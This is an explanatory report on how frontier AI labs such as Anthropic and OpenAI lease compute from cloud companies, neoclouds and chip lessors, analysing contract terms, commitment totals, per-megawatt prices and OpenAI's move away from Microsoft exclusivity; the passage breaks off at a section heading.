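# Cloud rental and compute contracts as a way of pooling a country's AI compute

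## Leased compute and the question of who can pool a nation's chips

AI compute is the computing power that companies use to train and run AI models. It comes from specialised chips, called accelerators, housed in data centers by the tens of thousands. OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT) and Anthropic (the maker of Claude) are two of the heaviest users of AI compute but own very little of it. They rent from companies that own the chips, several of which also sell competing AI models. One laboratory can rent chips from many owners, which raises the question of who, if anyone, could pool a country's AI compute for a single project. People more often ask this question about governments.

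### What compute does and how people count it

A frontier lab, a company that trains some of the world's most capable models, needs compute at every stage. Training runs a model over huge quantities of text and other data and adjusts the model's internal numbers until its predictions improve. Before committing to a big run, the lab tests ideas in smaller ones, and these experiments are expensive. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI progress, estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, and that only about a tenth of that went to the final training runs of released models. A finished model needs compute again each time a customer uses it, a stage called inference.

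A lab can use the same chips for all of these purposes, so it has to ration them. In its *Form S-1* (2026), the share-sale prospectus it filed with the US securities regulator on October 26, 2026, Anthropic described its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. Of that, $2.38 billion went to serving paying customers and, by Tom's Hardware's estimate, at least $5.93 billion went to training, research and internal use. OpenAI split its 2025 compute roughly evenly between research and inference, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). For pooling, the ability to shift chips between uses matters more than the split in any one year. A lab that rents chips to serve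 customers could move many of them to research, but it would lose the revenue that pays the rent.

People measure compute in chips, electric power or money, but there is no exact conversion between them. Chips differ in performance, so Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* converts them to H100-equivalents by dividing each chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by that of Nvidia's H100. Google's TPUv7 comes out at about 2.3, so a million of them equal about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

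Data-center builders quote capacity as power, in megawatts or gigawatts (a thousand megawatts). A site draws roughly twice the rated power of its chips, because servers, networks and buildings need electricity too. OpenAI disclosed about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI translated into 103,000, 386,000 and 1.7 million H100-equivalents. That is roughly 500,000 H100-equivalents per gigawatt at the start and 900,000 at the end. The inputs are rounded, but the increase is clear. Newer chips do more computing with the same electricity, so a gigawatt promised for 2028 will provide more computing than a gigawatt does today.

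Price is the loosest measure, since it may cover building a site or renting it. OpenAI executives put the cost of building a gigawatt of AI capacity at around $50 billion, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI has now signed $1 trillion worth of AI infrastructure contracts*. Anthropic reportedly agreed to pay about $45 billion to rent 460 megawatts for six years (Kobie 2026, in *Reports*), or some $16 billion per gigawatt per year. A cruder estimate for OpenAI gives a similar rate. Media reports put its 2025 cloud spending at $16 billion, and its capacity averaged perhaps 1.25 gigawatts if it grew evenly, so it paid about $13 billion per gigawatt. At those rates, a supplier would collect rent equal to the building cost in three or four years, before paying for power, staff and interest.

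### The parties to the market

The chain starts with chip makers. Nvidia and AMD sell accelerators, Google develops its own TPU line with the chip company Broadcom, and Amazon has Trainium. Anthropic uses all four families.

Most of these chips end up with the hyperscalers, the very large cloud companies. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The neoclouds come next. They are newer companies, such as CoreWeave, Nscale and Lambda, whose main business is renting out AI chips. Data-center developers supply the land, building and grid connection. Some of them, like TeraWulf and Hut 8, used to mine cryptocurrency. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic is racing to obtain the AI boom’s most vital resource*, Amazon and Microsoft have long queues of customers, while neoclouds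 and former miners already have land and power and can often deliver sooner.

Among the frontier labs, OpenAI and Anthropic are independent and rent their compute. Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs belong to parent companies that own very large numbers of chips but also need them for advertising, recommendations and, in Google's case, cloud customers. SpaceXAI (formerly xAI, now part of SpaceX) began as the only independent frontier lab that owned most of its compute, and has since started renting some of it to Anthropic, Google and others.

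One company often fills several of these roles. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*, Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell Anthropic computing power, resell Claude and compete with Anthropic, and Amazon and Google also invest in it. Microsoft rents chips from neoclouds and rents them out to its own customers. Meta, which owns about a tenth of the world's AI compute, rents more from Google. Tenants have also begun to take on some of their suppliers' work. Anthropic now buys some chips and cooling equipment and helps design data centers that other companies will build and operate.

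### Pooling by order and pooling by contract

Governments have long cared how much computing power their countries hold. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) traces that interest through public supercomputers such as Japan's Fugaku, which cost nearly $1 billion, and newer state-funded machines for AI. But a country's total compute can be a poor guide to its position in a race to build the most capable AI. Much of that compute runs recommendation systems and other work unrelated to frontier models. The rest may be split among rival labs that keep their results to themselves, so that five labs with a fifth of the chips each will repeat many of one another's experiments. If most research compute goes to exploratory work, as Epoch's estimate for OpenAI implies, the labs are duplicating the largest part of their research.

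The size of the largest project that one decision-maker can direct may matter more than the country's total compute. A fair objection, raised in Epoch's analysis, is that a competitor who learns from the frontier what works can copy the result for a fraction of the original cost. The more findings leak between labs, through publications or staff who change employers, the less a country loses by spreading its chips among them.

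A government could order a country's compute to be pooled. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, urged a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across most kinds of work. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) considers the most centralised option, a single project under direct government control, and notes that it might monopolise the necessary compute and so amount to a ban on frontier training elsewhere. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) allows for softer forms of government involvement that might later grow into a full national project. It also argues that centralising would make it simpler for a government to slow or halt AI development, because there would be fewer developers to coordinate.

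A market could pool a country's AI compute through contracts of the kind labs already sign. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), which compares private, national and allied projects, says the cost of frontier training drove every frontier AI company into a compute partnership with a large technology company. In such a pool, the owners keep the chips on their books and in their buildings but transfer the right to decide what the chips compute.

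A government order could cover researchers, trade secrets and trained models as well as hardware, and could bind unwilling owners, whereas a lease provides only computing capacity, from a willing seller, until a fixed date. A lease still keeps rivals from using the chips, because two labs cannot use the same chip at the same time. Erik Bernhardsson, who runs the computing company Modal, told the Indian Express that "Anthropic is gobbling up a lot of the capacity". According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*, published in May 2026, hourly prices for AI chips had risen by about 30% that year. Neither a lease nor an order would turn the chips into one machine. Anthropic's rented Trainium, TPU and Nvidia chips are at different sites, and the company matches each workload to the hardware that suits it.

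### The pooled share

A simple fraction captures how far either process has gone:

pooled share = (compute the lab owns + compute it rents and has received) ÷ the country's installed AI compute

Suppose a country has 100,000 identical accelerators. Four cloud companies own 22,000 each, Lab B owns 10,000 and Lab A owns 2,000. Lab A then rents 10,000 from each cloud company and 5,000 from Lab B, its competitor.

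| Company | Owns | Leases to Lab A | Keeps or leases to others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four cloud companies, each | 22,000 | 10,000 | 12,000 |
| Lab B | 10,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Lab A | 2,000 | – | 2,000 |

Lab A directs 47,000 chips, a pooled share of 47%, but a regulator who looked only at ownership would see a dispersed industry in which no owner has more than 22% of the chips and Lab A has the fewest. Lab B's pooled share is 5%, because the 5,000 chips it has leased out count only toward the tenant's share, to avoid counting them twice.

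Each term is hard to estimate from real data. Epoch AI's ownership figures count rented chips as the cloud company's, which is why OpenAI and Anthropic barely appear in them. Epoch AI does not yet track which country the chips are in, and an American company may well build abroad. Installed compute also lags behind sales. Chip makers had shipped about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and Epoch AI estimated that 16 million were running if installation takes one quarter and 12 million if it takes two. That difference alone raises OpenAI's share of the world's compute from about 11% to more than 14%. OpenAI also earns money from chips on which Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for Microsoft's own customers. Its pooled share excludes these chips because it does not control them, but they might add around a quarter to its total.

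### Owning, using and being promised

The formula counts rented compute only once the lab has received it. News reports can make this confusing because announcements tend to give a figure in billions of dollars whether a lab owns chips, has the right to use them today, or has a contract for chips that will arrive in 2028.

Anthropic's accounts separate owned assets, compute in use, and future leases. In the first half of 2026 the company spent $482 million on property and equipment, which roughly measures what it spent on owned assets, and the $8.95 billion already mentioned on compute in use. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports that leases the company had agreed to but that had not yet begun came to about $321.4 billion at the end of June. Only the first two figures bear on its pooled share at that date, since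 these leases are for future compute. The Indian Express put the company's total commitments to compute and chips at $895.4 billion through 2045, while the company expected to have a little more than 3.5 gigawatts in 2026.

Promises of future compute also vary in reliability. In April 2026 Anthropic announced a deal, backed by two very large companies, for "multiple gigawatts" of Google chips that it expected to come online from 2027. Four months later it signed a six-year, $10 billion contract with Volta, a cloud company that had only just launched, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic signs a $10bn compute deal with a week-old cloud startup*. Both deals count toward the headline total, although neither provided any chips on the day it was signed.

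A promise of future chips does not always raise a lab's pooled share, even if the supplier delivers them. Suppose Lab A in the example signs for another 20,000 chips that arrive in two years, while the country's stock doubles to 200,000. Lab A then directs 67,000 chips, but its pooled share has fallen from 47% to about 34%.

### Why the length of a takeoff matters

Takeoff is a period in which AI progress becomes very fast, perhaps because AI systems do the AI research. Nobody knows whether it would last months or many years. The idea already shapes how labs think about compute. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi read "closing the loop", or having AI improve AI, as Anthropic's core business plan. A takeoff would also change how labs use their chips. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* describes a leading company whose AI systems have taken over its research. The forecast allocates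 35% of that company's compute to the AI systems' experiments and only 5 to 10% to running the AI researchers.

The length of a takeoff matters because contracted compute takes time to arrive. Anthropic has linked its recent growth to capacity that it bought 12 to 18 months ahead. If a takeoff lasted six months, most of what a lab ordered on the first day would arrive after it ended, and the lab would have to make do with the chips it already directed plus whatever it could rent at short notice, usually at a higher price. If it lasted four or five years, most of today's commitments would come due during it, on terms that both sides had agreed in calmer times, and the owners would by then have a much better idea of what their chips were worth.

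## What a compute contract gives the lab that signs it

The clauses of a contract for future compute determine how far a lab can rely on it. Labs rarely publish these contracts, but Anthropic had to describe its largest ones to investors in its October 2026 prospectus, so its terms are the best available example. It revised the description on November 2. The table draws on Tom's Hardware's summary of the first version and on the revised minimums in Sean's *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (2026).

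| Supplier | What Anthropic gets | Amount | Period | When Anthropic can leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Cloud capacity on TPUs | At least $121.3bn | April 2026 to July 2033 | Google's uncured material breach |
| Amazon | Cloud capacity, including Trainium | At least $110.0bn | May 2026 to April 2036 | Amazon's uncured material breach |
| Microsoft | Cloud capacity on Nvidia chips | At least $44.9bn | November 2026 to mid-2033 | Microsoft's uncured material breach, or any tranche it has not delivered |
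| Broadcom | Five-year leases of TPU equipment | About $161.2bn | Some from 2026, more from 2027 | Only on a default |
| Nscale | Nvidia Vera Rubin systems | Up to $44.6bn | Into 2033 | Missed delivery or availability targets, uncured material breach |
| Lambda | Nvidia chips | About $41.3bn | Into 2034 | Missed delivery milestones, uncured material breach; $34.9bn depends on a facility lease |
| AMD | Instinct MI450 chips | Expected to exceed $20bn, with no fixed sum | First capacity in 2027 | AMD's uncured material breach |

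Anthropic also rents Nvidia chips from SpaceX, on terms that will let either side leave at 90 days' notice from early 2027.

### Which machines, and when

Dedicated capacity means the supplier sets aside particular machines for one customer. Nscale, a British neocloud, has to install Nvidia's Vera Rubin systems at its Monarch campus in West Virginia and run them for Anthropic. Amazon's Rainier campus is for training and running Anthropic's models, according to Mint's *Why Anthropic could owe Amazon $110 b*.

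The big cloud contracts set minimum amounts of spending. Anthropic has promised to spend $110 billion with Amazon by 2036, but it did not tell investors how much of that will pay for Trainium chips. Such a minimum fixes what Anthropic owes but does not reserve any particular chip. The contracts may well contain reservations that the prospectus leaves out. Still, Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, quoted Anthropic's warning that Amazon, Google and Microsoft might "prioritize their own compute needs". Anthropic wrote in a draft of the prospectus that the three had been unwilling to supply all the capacity it required, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New Prospectus Shows Revenue Is Growing Fast*.

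Suppliers deliver large contracts in tranches, each with its own date. Nscale's share-sale prospectus, updated on November 12, gives an example. According to Trading Center's *Nvidia, Nscale ordina i chip per Anthropic e cerca fondi*, Nscale and Anthropic divided the Monarch project into four tranches, and Anthropic has options to extend each one. A tranche's service period doesn't start, and Anthropic pays nothing for it, until Anthropic accepts the tranche by agreeing that the machines meet the specification. Servers that arrive in West Virginia therefore add nothing to Anthropic's share of the pooled compute until Anthropic accepts their tranche.

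Anthropic also has the right to negotiate for capacity in the rest of the campus. ServerNews' *Nscale ввела в эксплуатацию два ЦОД и 25 тыс. ИИ-ускорителей* reported that Anthropic used this right for the second building on September 29, which gave the two companies 60 days to negotiate in good faith. Once they sign, Anthropic has 15 working days to request capacity in the third building, which starts another 60 days of talks. A right to negotiate is worth less than a right to buy at a fixed price, though it presumably holds off other bidders during the talks.

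A letter of intent is weaker still. According to Data Centre Review's *Anthropic reportedly behind Nscale's $45bn AI compute contract*, Microsoft signed one with Nscale in March 2026 for up to 1.35 gigawatts at the same campus, with around 430,000 Vera Rubin chips, and withdrew that summer. Anthropic got its capacity because Microsoft could leave so easily.

### Paying for idle chips

Under a take-or-pay term, the buyer pays for capacity whether or not it uses it. Google and Amazon enforce this through a true-up, a payment that covers any shortfall. If Anthropic bought only $90 billion of Amazon's services by April 2036, it would owe Amazon the remaining $20 billion of its commitment. CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout* quotes a draft, seen by Reuters, in which Anthropic wrote, "If our actual spend falls short, we must pay Google the difference." Neoclouds rely on the same term.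 ServerNews put Nscale's take-or-pay contracts with all its customers at $105.8 billion. Only $6.4 billion of that came from contracts already in service.

Take-or-pay contracts keep chips with one lab through a slump that would otherwise return them to the market. An ordinary cloud customer who needs less compute switches machines off, and the cloud company rents them to someone else. A lab with a take-or-pay contract saves nothing by doing this while its spending is below the contract's minimum. If demand for Claude fell, for example, Anthropic's cheapest response would be to give the idle chips to its researchers.

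The lab could also try to sublet compute it does not need. Ordinary cloud terms usually forbid customers to resell the service, and public accounts of Anthropic's contracts mention no exception. Even with permission, some of the hardware would be hard to sublet. According to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4B in data center commitments*, Andrew Giudici of the ratings agency KBRA noted that Google's TPUs carry a higher re-leasing risk than Nvidia's chips because fewer companies can use them. A ban on resale makes over-ordering more expensive for a lab. It also prevents the lab from selling its surplus to rivals, who might be the most eager buyers.

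### Getting out

Anthropic can end its Google and Amazon contracts only if the supplier commits a material (serious) breach and fails to fix it. A better chip from another company or a fall in market prices would not be grounds for leaving. Under the stricter Broadcom leases, neither side can cancel except on a default, and certain defaults by Anthropic could make much of the remaining rent due immediately, according to CNA's *Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease its chips*.

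Several suppliers compete with Anthropic, so their rights to end a contract matter as much as its own. A lab's pooled share would be worth very little in a race if its supplier could take back the chips at will. Neither side can cancel the Broadcom leases, but published summaries give little detail on when Google, Amazon or Microsoft could end or cut back their service. Anthropic warned investors that suppliers might curtail, reprice or terminate its access to compute, but companies list even unlikely risks in a prospectus, so the warning is weak evidence that the contracts allow it.

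Compute costs more on looser terms. Anthropic received $5.0 billion of short-term compute in the third quarter of 2026 and told investors that it "currently costs significantly more" than comparable compute under multi-year contracts, according to *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). Cape Fear Advisors, which publishes a financial newsletter, calculated that Anthropic's compute bill rose from 48 to 58 cents per dollar of revenue in one quarter.

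### When the supplier is late

If Microsoft misses a delivery, Anthropic can cancel the undelivered tranche and keep the rest of the contract. Microsoft rents some of its capacity from other companies, and according to Sean, it told investors in late October that some of those chips were running late. A lab's compute can therefore be delayed by a company it has no contract with.

Nscale faces penalties under its Anthropic contract if it delivers late, and if a tranche misses its deadline, Anthropic may be able to drop that tranche and owe nothing more on it. One provision excuses some delays caused by an industry-wide shortage of GPU systems, but only if Nscale placed binding orders within a set window. According to Trading Center, this helps explain why Nscale ordered chips before it had the money for them. Nscale cannot now postpone, reduce or cancel some of those orders on its own. It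 has warned that "there can be no assurance" it will obtain the financing (Sen, *Nvidia-Backed Nscale Warns It Needs More 'Financing' Amid $44.6B Anthropic Contract*).

Penalties and a right to walk away protect Anthropic's money, but they don't supply the missing chips. A lab that drops a late tranche has to replace it with whatever is on the market then, and if chips are scarce enough to make one supplier late, other suppliers will probably be short as well. For a lab trying to pool compute by a certain date, a supplier's record of delivering on time may matter more than a generous late-delivery clause.

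### Conditions on money, buildings and permits

Some contracts take full effect only if the supplier first secures something from a third party. Nscale must use its "best efforts" to raise financing. Either side can end $34.9 billion of the Lambda contract, about 85% of the deal, if Lambda does not obtain its facility lease in time. AMD's commitment instead depends on price, financing and capacity terms that the two companies have yet to settle. In the November revision, Anthropic added a warning that some of its suppliers rely on outside lenders to buy chips and might delay, reprice or fail to deliver capacity if they could no longer get loans.

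Sources disagree about whether lenders are about to pull back. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) used Anthropic's build-out as a test case in August and concluded that money was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to growth in frontier compute. Cape Fear Advisors quoted Elon Musk as writing in October that debt markets had "almost entirely shut off" lending to companies without substantial revenue outside AI data centers. Musk is not neutral, because he runs SpaceX, which competes with those companies to rent chips to Anthropic. In November Nscale had firm chip orders but no binding commitments from lenders for the Anthropic project, which fits his account better than Epoch's. But Nscale is a young company that lost $1.69 billion in nine months, so its difficulties are weak evidence about Google's or Amazon's ability to borrow.

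A lack of electricity can also stop a project that has a willing customer. Microsoft planned to lease all 50 megawatts of an Nscale site in Loughton, England, but abandoned the plan in October because grid officials did not expect to power the site before the 2030s, Sen reported. Nscale will generate its own power at Monarch. Standard generating equipment has waiting lists of several years, so the company will link roughly 1,000 smaller gas generators, according to The Information.

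### Who controls the machines

Labs rent compute under three legal forms, and larger arrangements often combine them.

| | Cloud service agreement | Lease of chips | Lease of a powered building |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who owns the chips | The cloud company | A leasing company | The tenant, or whoever finances its chips |
| Who runs the site | The cloud company | A data-center operator | The landlord runs power and cooling, the tenant runs the machines |
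| Who chooses the hardware | The cloud company, within the contract | The lab | The lab |
| Who decides what the chips compute | The lab | The lab | The lab |
| Usual length in Anthropic's case | 6 to 10 years | 5 years | Up to 20 years, probably |

Under a cloud service agreement, the lab uses the supplier's machines remotely. The supplier's staff repair them, run the network and control access to the building. The supplier also learns roughly how much compute the lab uses and when. According to Forlini, Anthropic told investors that its cloud suppliers might "gain insight" into its operations that would help them compete against it.

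In a chip lease, a financing company buys the equipment and rents it to the lab. In Anthropic's largest such deal, UA.News reported, Bank of America, Citi, Morgan Stanley and Blackstone agreed on October 26 to finance a new company that will buy $63 billion of Broadcom chips and network equipment and lease them to Anthropic from 2027, with a partial guarantee from Broadcom. The financing company makes its money from rent and has no AI models of its own, so it has little reason to interfere with Anthropic's work.

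Under Anthropic Direct, the company's plan to depend less on cloud providers, Anthropic selects and leases the chips, while partners find the land and power and run dedicated data centers to house them. Anthropic will legally own very little of these data centers, though Forlini described the plan as Anthropic setting up its own. Anthropic secures buildings early and puts off its chip commitments "until our specific compute needs are more certain", Cape Fear Advisors reported. This order is unusual, but it makes sense because a building with power takes years to obtain and newer chips overtake a given chip within a few years.

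A lease of a powered building gives the tenant the most control, because the tenant installs and runs its own machines, but it is also the longest commitment. Forlini put the terms of Anthropic's various commitments at between one and 20 years, with the last ending in 2045. The longest are very probably building leases, since today's chips would be obsolete by then. According to AAP, Microsoft's abandoned deal at Monarch would have combined an initial term of several years for computing services with a long lease on the data center. Presumably Microsoft would have kept the site after the first chips wore out.

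The lab decides what the chips compute under all three forms, but they differ in how someone else could take the chips away. A cloud company has the technical means to cut off a customer at any time, and only the contract and the lost revenue restrain it. A chip lessor normally has to wait for the tenant to default. A landlord controls the power supply but would need a legal reason to shut it off. In a serious conflict with its suppliers, a lab with leased chips in buildings run by neutral operators would be much harder to cut off than one that depended on Google's or Amazon's cloud.

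A lab can pool rented capacity at many sites only if it can move work between them. Anthropic says its software for matching workloads to chips took years to build. That software also makes it easier to shift work if one supplier fails, though the chip families are not fully interchangeable.

### Why the totals run from $517 billion to $895 billion

News reports of Anthropic's total compute commitments differ by almost $400 billion, mostly because they come from different dates and count different things. The lowest figure, $517 billion, is The Information's total for the deals Anthropic struck over eleven months (*How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months*).

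| Total | Source | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| $517bn | The Information | Deals over eleven months |
| $518bn | CNA, September 29 | Six suppliers, from a draft prospectus |
| $542–567bn | Forlini, October 26 | $417bn starting in 2026 and 2027, plus $125–150bn for 2028 to 2031 |
| Over $600bn, plus up to $150bn | Asianet Newsable | A later draft, with a possible further deal |
| $782–807bn | Tom's Hardware | All the deals with stated amounts in the first public version |
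| $895.4bn | Anthropic, November 2 | Commitments of every kind, to 2045 |

CNA's figure helps explain most of the others. Its six amounts were $111.1 billion for Google, $110 billion for Amazon, $31.4 billion for Microsoft, $161.2 billion for Broadcom's leases, up to $84.5 billion for SpaceX's AI business and $20 billion for AMD. They add up to $518.2 billion. Adding $44.6 billion for Nscale and $41.3 billion for Lambda brings the total to $604.1 billion, which matches the "over $600 billion" in the later draft.

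By the first public version, the SpaceX ceiling had risen by $36 billion, Microsoft's minimum by $13.5 billion and Google's by $3.4 billion, bringing the sum to $657 billion. Adding an estimated $125 to 150 billion for TPU capacity that Google and other providers would deliver between 2028 and 2031 brings the total to $782 to 807 billion. MarketWatch also arrived at $807 billion, and IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) cautioned that this figure mixes firm commitments with potential spending. Anthropic left its own total blank in the first public version.

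Forlini's article presents the $417 billion as a deal that Anthropic signed on December 31, 2025, but Anthropic signed its Google and Amazon contracts in March and April 2026. The date may be the end of an accounting year, with the $417 billion covering what Anthropic signed afterwards. Reports put the Broadcom leases at either $125.2 billion or $161.2 billion. The $36 billion difference matches the size of an earlier chip lease reported in Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, so the larger figure probably includes that lease.

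In the November revision, Anthropic gave a total of $895.4 billion. With Google's minimum updated to $121.3 billion, the named deals add up to at most $814 billion, leaving at least $80 billion in contracts without a stated amount. That gap is larger if Anthropic counted only part of the SpaceX ceiling or left out the later TPU capacity. Some of it could be building leases that run to 2045 and smaller deals, such as the $10 billion Volta contract and a reported $50 billion contract with the cloud company Fluidstack, both listed in IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic Strikes $45 Billion Deal With Nscale for AI Computing Power*.

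### How much is firm

Anthropic labelled $213.8 billion of the $895.4 billion, or 24%, as subject to termination rights or to conditions such as a supplier's ability to obtain "financing, facilities, or regulatory approvals". The Nscale, Lambda and AMD contracts carry such conditions and total about $106 billion. The remaining $108 billion or so must come from arrangements that the published accounts do not identify. The SpaceX deals cannot account for much of it, because they would cost about $37 billion a year at full delivery and Anthropic expects to pay only $4.3 billion of the conditional money before October 2027.

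At the other end, Anthropic has to pay $437 billion, or 49% of the total, unless the supplier fails to perform. This group consists of the three cloud minimums and the Broadcom leases. If the two groups do not overlap, about $244 billion remains, and public reports do not show how binding it is. CNA put the non-cancelable share of the September draft at "about 80 per cent", which was right for the six suppliers in it, because the cloud minimums and Broadcom leases made up $414 billion of the $518 billion. The share has since fallen because most of the newer deals carry more conditions.

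A firm commitment also needs a buyer who can pay. Anthropic expects to pay $69.8 billion in the twelve months after September 2026, slightly more than its annualized third-quarter revenue. It had about $147 billion in cash, short-term investments and unused credit, so the next year looks safe, but its ability to pay in later years depends on revenue growth. Tom's Hardware estimated that the five largest deals would cost about $103 billion a year once fully delivered, roughly one and a half times that annualized revenue. If revenue does not grow enough, Anthropic and its suppliers would probably renegotiate, regardless of the contract terms.

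### The price of a megawatt

Anthropic's reported Nscale deal costs about $16 million per megawatt per year, more than the roughly $13 million OpenAI appears to pay Oracle. The Oracle deal is worth $300 billion over five years, according to Observer's *Anthropic Strikes Major Compute Deal With Google, Echoing OpenAI’s Chip Alliances* (2025), and reportedly covers 4.5 gigawatts.

Nscale: $45 billion ÷ (460 MW × 6 years) ≈ $16.3 million per megawatt-year

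Oracle: $300 billion ÷ (4,500 MW × 5 years) ≈ $13.3 million per megawatt-year

Anthropic seems to pay about 22% more, but the calculation assumes that all 4.5 gigawatts of Oracle's capacity are available from the first day, which is not possible. If Oracle delivered the capacity evenly over the first two years, OpenAI would have an average of 3.6 gigawatts over the five years, and the price would be $16.7 million. The Nscale figure does not need this correction, because the service period for each tranche starts when that tranche is accepted. A gradual start at Oracle could therefore explain the whole gap.

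The price gap could also arise because the companies count power differently. Some count only the electricity that reaches the computing equipment, while others include cooling and losses. If Nscale's 460 megawatts were equipment power and Oracle's 4.5 gigawatts covered whole sites, which used a quarter more power than their equipment alone, the two prices would again be almost equal. The companies' public figures don't show whether this is the case.

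Nscale might also be expected to charge more because it is a small borrower with a new site and its own power plant to build. It expects to spend $10 to 10.5 billion on the first building and its electrical systems, and $21 to 22 billion on computing equipment, Trading Center reported. If both figures are for Anthropic's 460 megawatts, the cost is about $70 billion per gigawatt, against the $50 billion or so that OpenAI executives have quoted. Earlier planning documents put the full 1.35-gigawatt campus and its power plant at about $71 billion, including $47 billion for chips, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic signs $45B compute deal with Britain’s Nscale*. That is about $53 billion per gigawatt. The first building may cost more per gigawatt because it includes costs that later ones will share, or because equipment has become more expensive, which Nscale gave as one reason for ordering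 early. Anthropic also signed in August 2026, after a year in which rental prices had risen, which is another reason to expect a higher price.

The $44.6 billion contract would bring in $12 to 14 billion more than Nscale expects to spend on construction and equipment. Nscale has to cover six years of interest, fuel and staff from that difference, so the price looks less generous than it first appears. Nscale would still own the building when the contract ends.

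A price per megawatt also doesn't account for what the chips can do. Microsoft's earlier plan implied about 3.1 kilowatts per Vera Rubin chip, including the chip's share of the site's other power use. At that rate, Anthropic's 460 megawatts would run about 147,000 chips, at close to $5.80 per chip per hour. If Oracle's chips are older, Nscale's more expensive megawatts could still provide cheaper computing.

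The same arithmetic gives implausibly low prices for the large cloud minimums. In a statement that its investor GIC republished, Anthropic announced up to five gigawatts of new capacity from Amazon. Dividing the $110 billion minimum by five gigawatts and ten years gives $2.2 million per megawatt-year, about a seventh of Nscale's price. Amazon's Trainium chips may be cheaper to rent than Nvidia's, but surely not by that much. At $13 to 16 million per megawatt-year, the $11 billion a year Anthropic has guaranteed would rent roughly 700 to 850 megawatts. Anthropic's firm commitment to Amazon therefore probably covers only about a sixth of the announced capacity, and the rest depends on whether Anthropic still wants it and Amazon still has it to spare.

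## How OpenAI moved from one supplier to many

OpenAI entered the AI boom with one large supplier, Microsoft, while Anthropic now has at least eight. In January 2023, when Microsoft made a multibillion-dollar investment in the lab, OpenAI (2023) announced that Microsoft's cloud, Azure, would stay the "exclusive cloud provider" for its research, its products and its API, the interface through which other companies' software uses its models. Microsoft gave up its exclusivity in stages between January 2025 and April 2026, and OpenAI signed with new chip owners during that period. This makes the case a fair test of how an exclusive contract affects a lab's ability to pool compute.

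The evidence on OpenAI's compute contracts is thinner than on Anthropic's. OpenAI filed its IPO papers confidentially in June 2026 (Wheatley, 2026, *OpenAI confidentially files its IPO paperwork*), so the terms of its contracts have to be pieced together from joint statements with Microsoft, suppliers' filings and the press.

### Exclusivity, with other people's chips

Microsoft (2023) described its role in almost the same words as OpenAI did, saying that Azure would power all of the lab's workloads. OpenAI could not directly rent idle chips from another cloud company, so its compute could grow only as fast as Microsoft was willing to supply it.

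Microsoft could also supply OpenAI with chips that it rented from other companies. In early 2023 it signed a deal with CoreWeave, then a start-up valued at $2 billion, to make sure that OpenAI would have enough compute, according to Reuters' *Microsoft inks computing infra deal with CoreWeave* (2023), which cited a CNBC report based on unnamed sources. Microsoft declined to comment. CoreWeave's prospectus later showed that Microsoft accounted for 62% of its $1.92 billion revenue in 2024, or about $1.2 billion, Fortune (2025) reported, but not whom that compute served. Even if all of that money had paid for OpenAI's work, it would have covered less than a quarter of the lab's compute bill, since Epoch AI put OpenAI's research compute alone at $5 billion that year.

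Oracle became a supplier in June 2024, again through Microsoft. Oracle (2024) announced that its cloud would "extend" the Azure platform to give OpenAI more capacity. According to The Decoder, OpenAI then clarified that it would use Oracle's machines for inference and "other needs", and that all pre-training of its frontier models (the long first stage of training) would continue on supercomputers built with Microsoft.

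By the end of 2024, OpenAI was probably using chips from three owners through a single cloud. Exclusivity had let OpenAI use hardware that Microsoft didn't own, but Microsoft could veto any other owner.

### A right of first refusal

On January 21, 2025, Microsoft (2025) announced that it would have a right of first refusal on new capacity instead of exclusivity. When OpenAI wanted more compute, Microsoft could choose to provide it, and if Microsoft declined, OpenAI could use another provider (heise online, *OpenAI may now also use cloud providers other than Microsoft*). The announcement left out details such as how long Microsoft had to decide and whether it had to match a competitor's price.

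The change cleared the way for Stargate, the $500 billion data-center project that OpenAI, Oracle and others announced the same day, according to GeekWire. Microsoft also allowed OpenAI to build its own capacity, "primarily for research and training of models", but OpenAI has mostly had other companies build capacity for it. Its capital spending was only $46 million in a quarter, according to *OpenAI's light balance sheet faces a hard IPO look* (Dina, 2026). That would pay for about one megawatt at the $50 billion per gigawatt that OpenAI's executives have quoted.

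A right of first refusal can deter other suppliers, who may spend months negotiating a deal only for the holder to take it. It deters them much less if the holder is itself short of chips. Microsoft was renting from CoreWeave at the time, so it probably had little spare capacity to offer, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had repeatedly complained about a lack of compute.

OpenAI signed its first direct contract with CoreWeave in March 2025 and added to it in May and September. A source told Cai and Hu (2025, *OpenAI taps Google in unprecedented cloud deal despite AI rivalry*) that OpenAI finalised a deal with Google's cloud in May, after several months of talks. Reuters (2025) reported that by September OpenAI had a $300 billion contract with Oracle and plans for three new Stargate sites with Oracle and two with SoftBank. Public documents do not show whether Microsoft turned down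 each of these deals or whether some fell under its general approval for research and training capacity.

### The October 2025 restructuring

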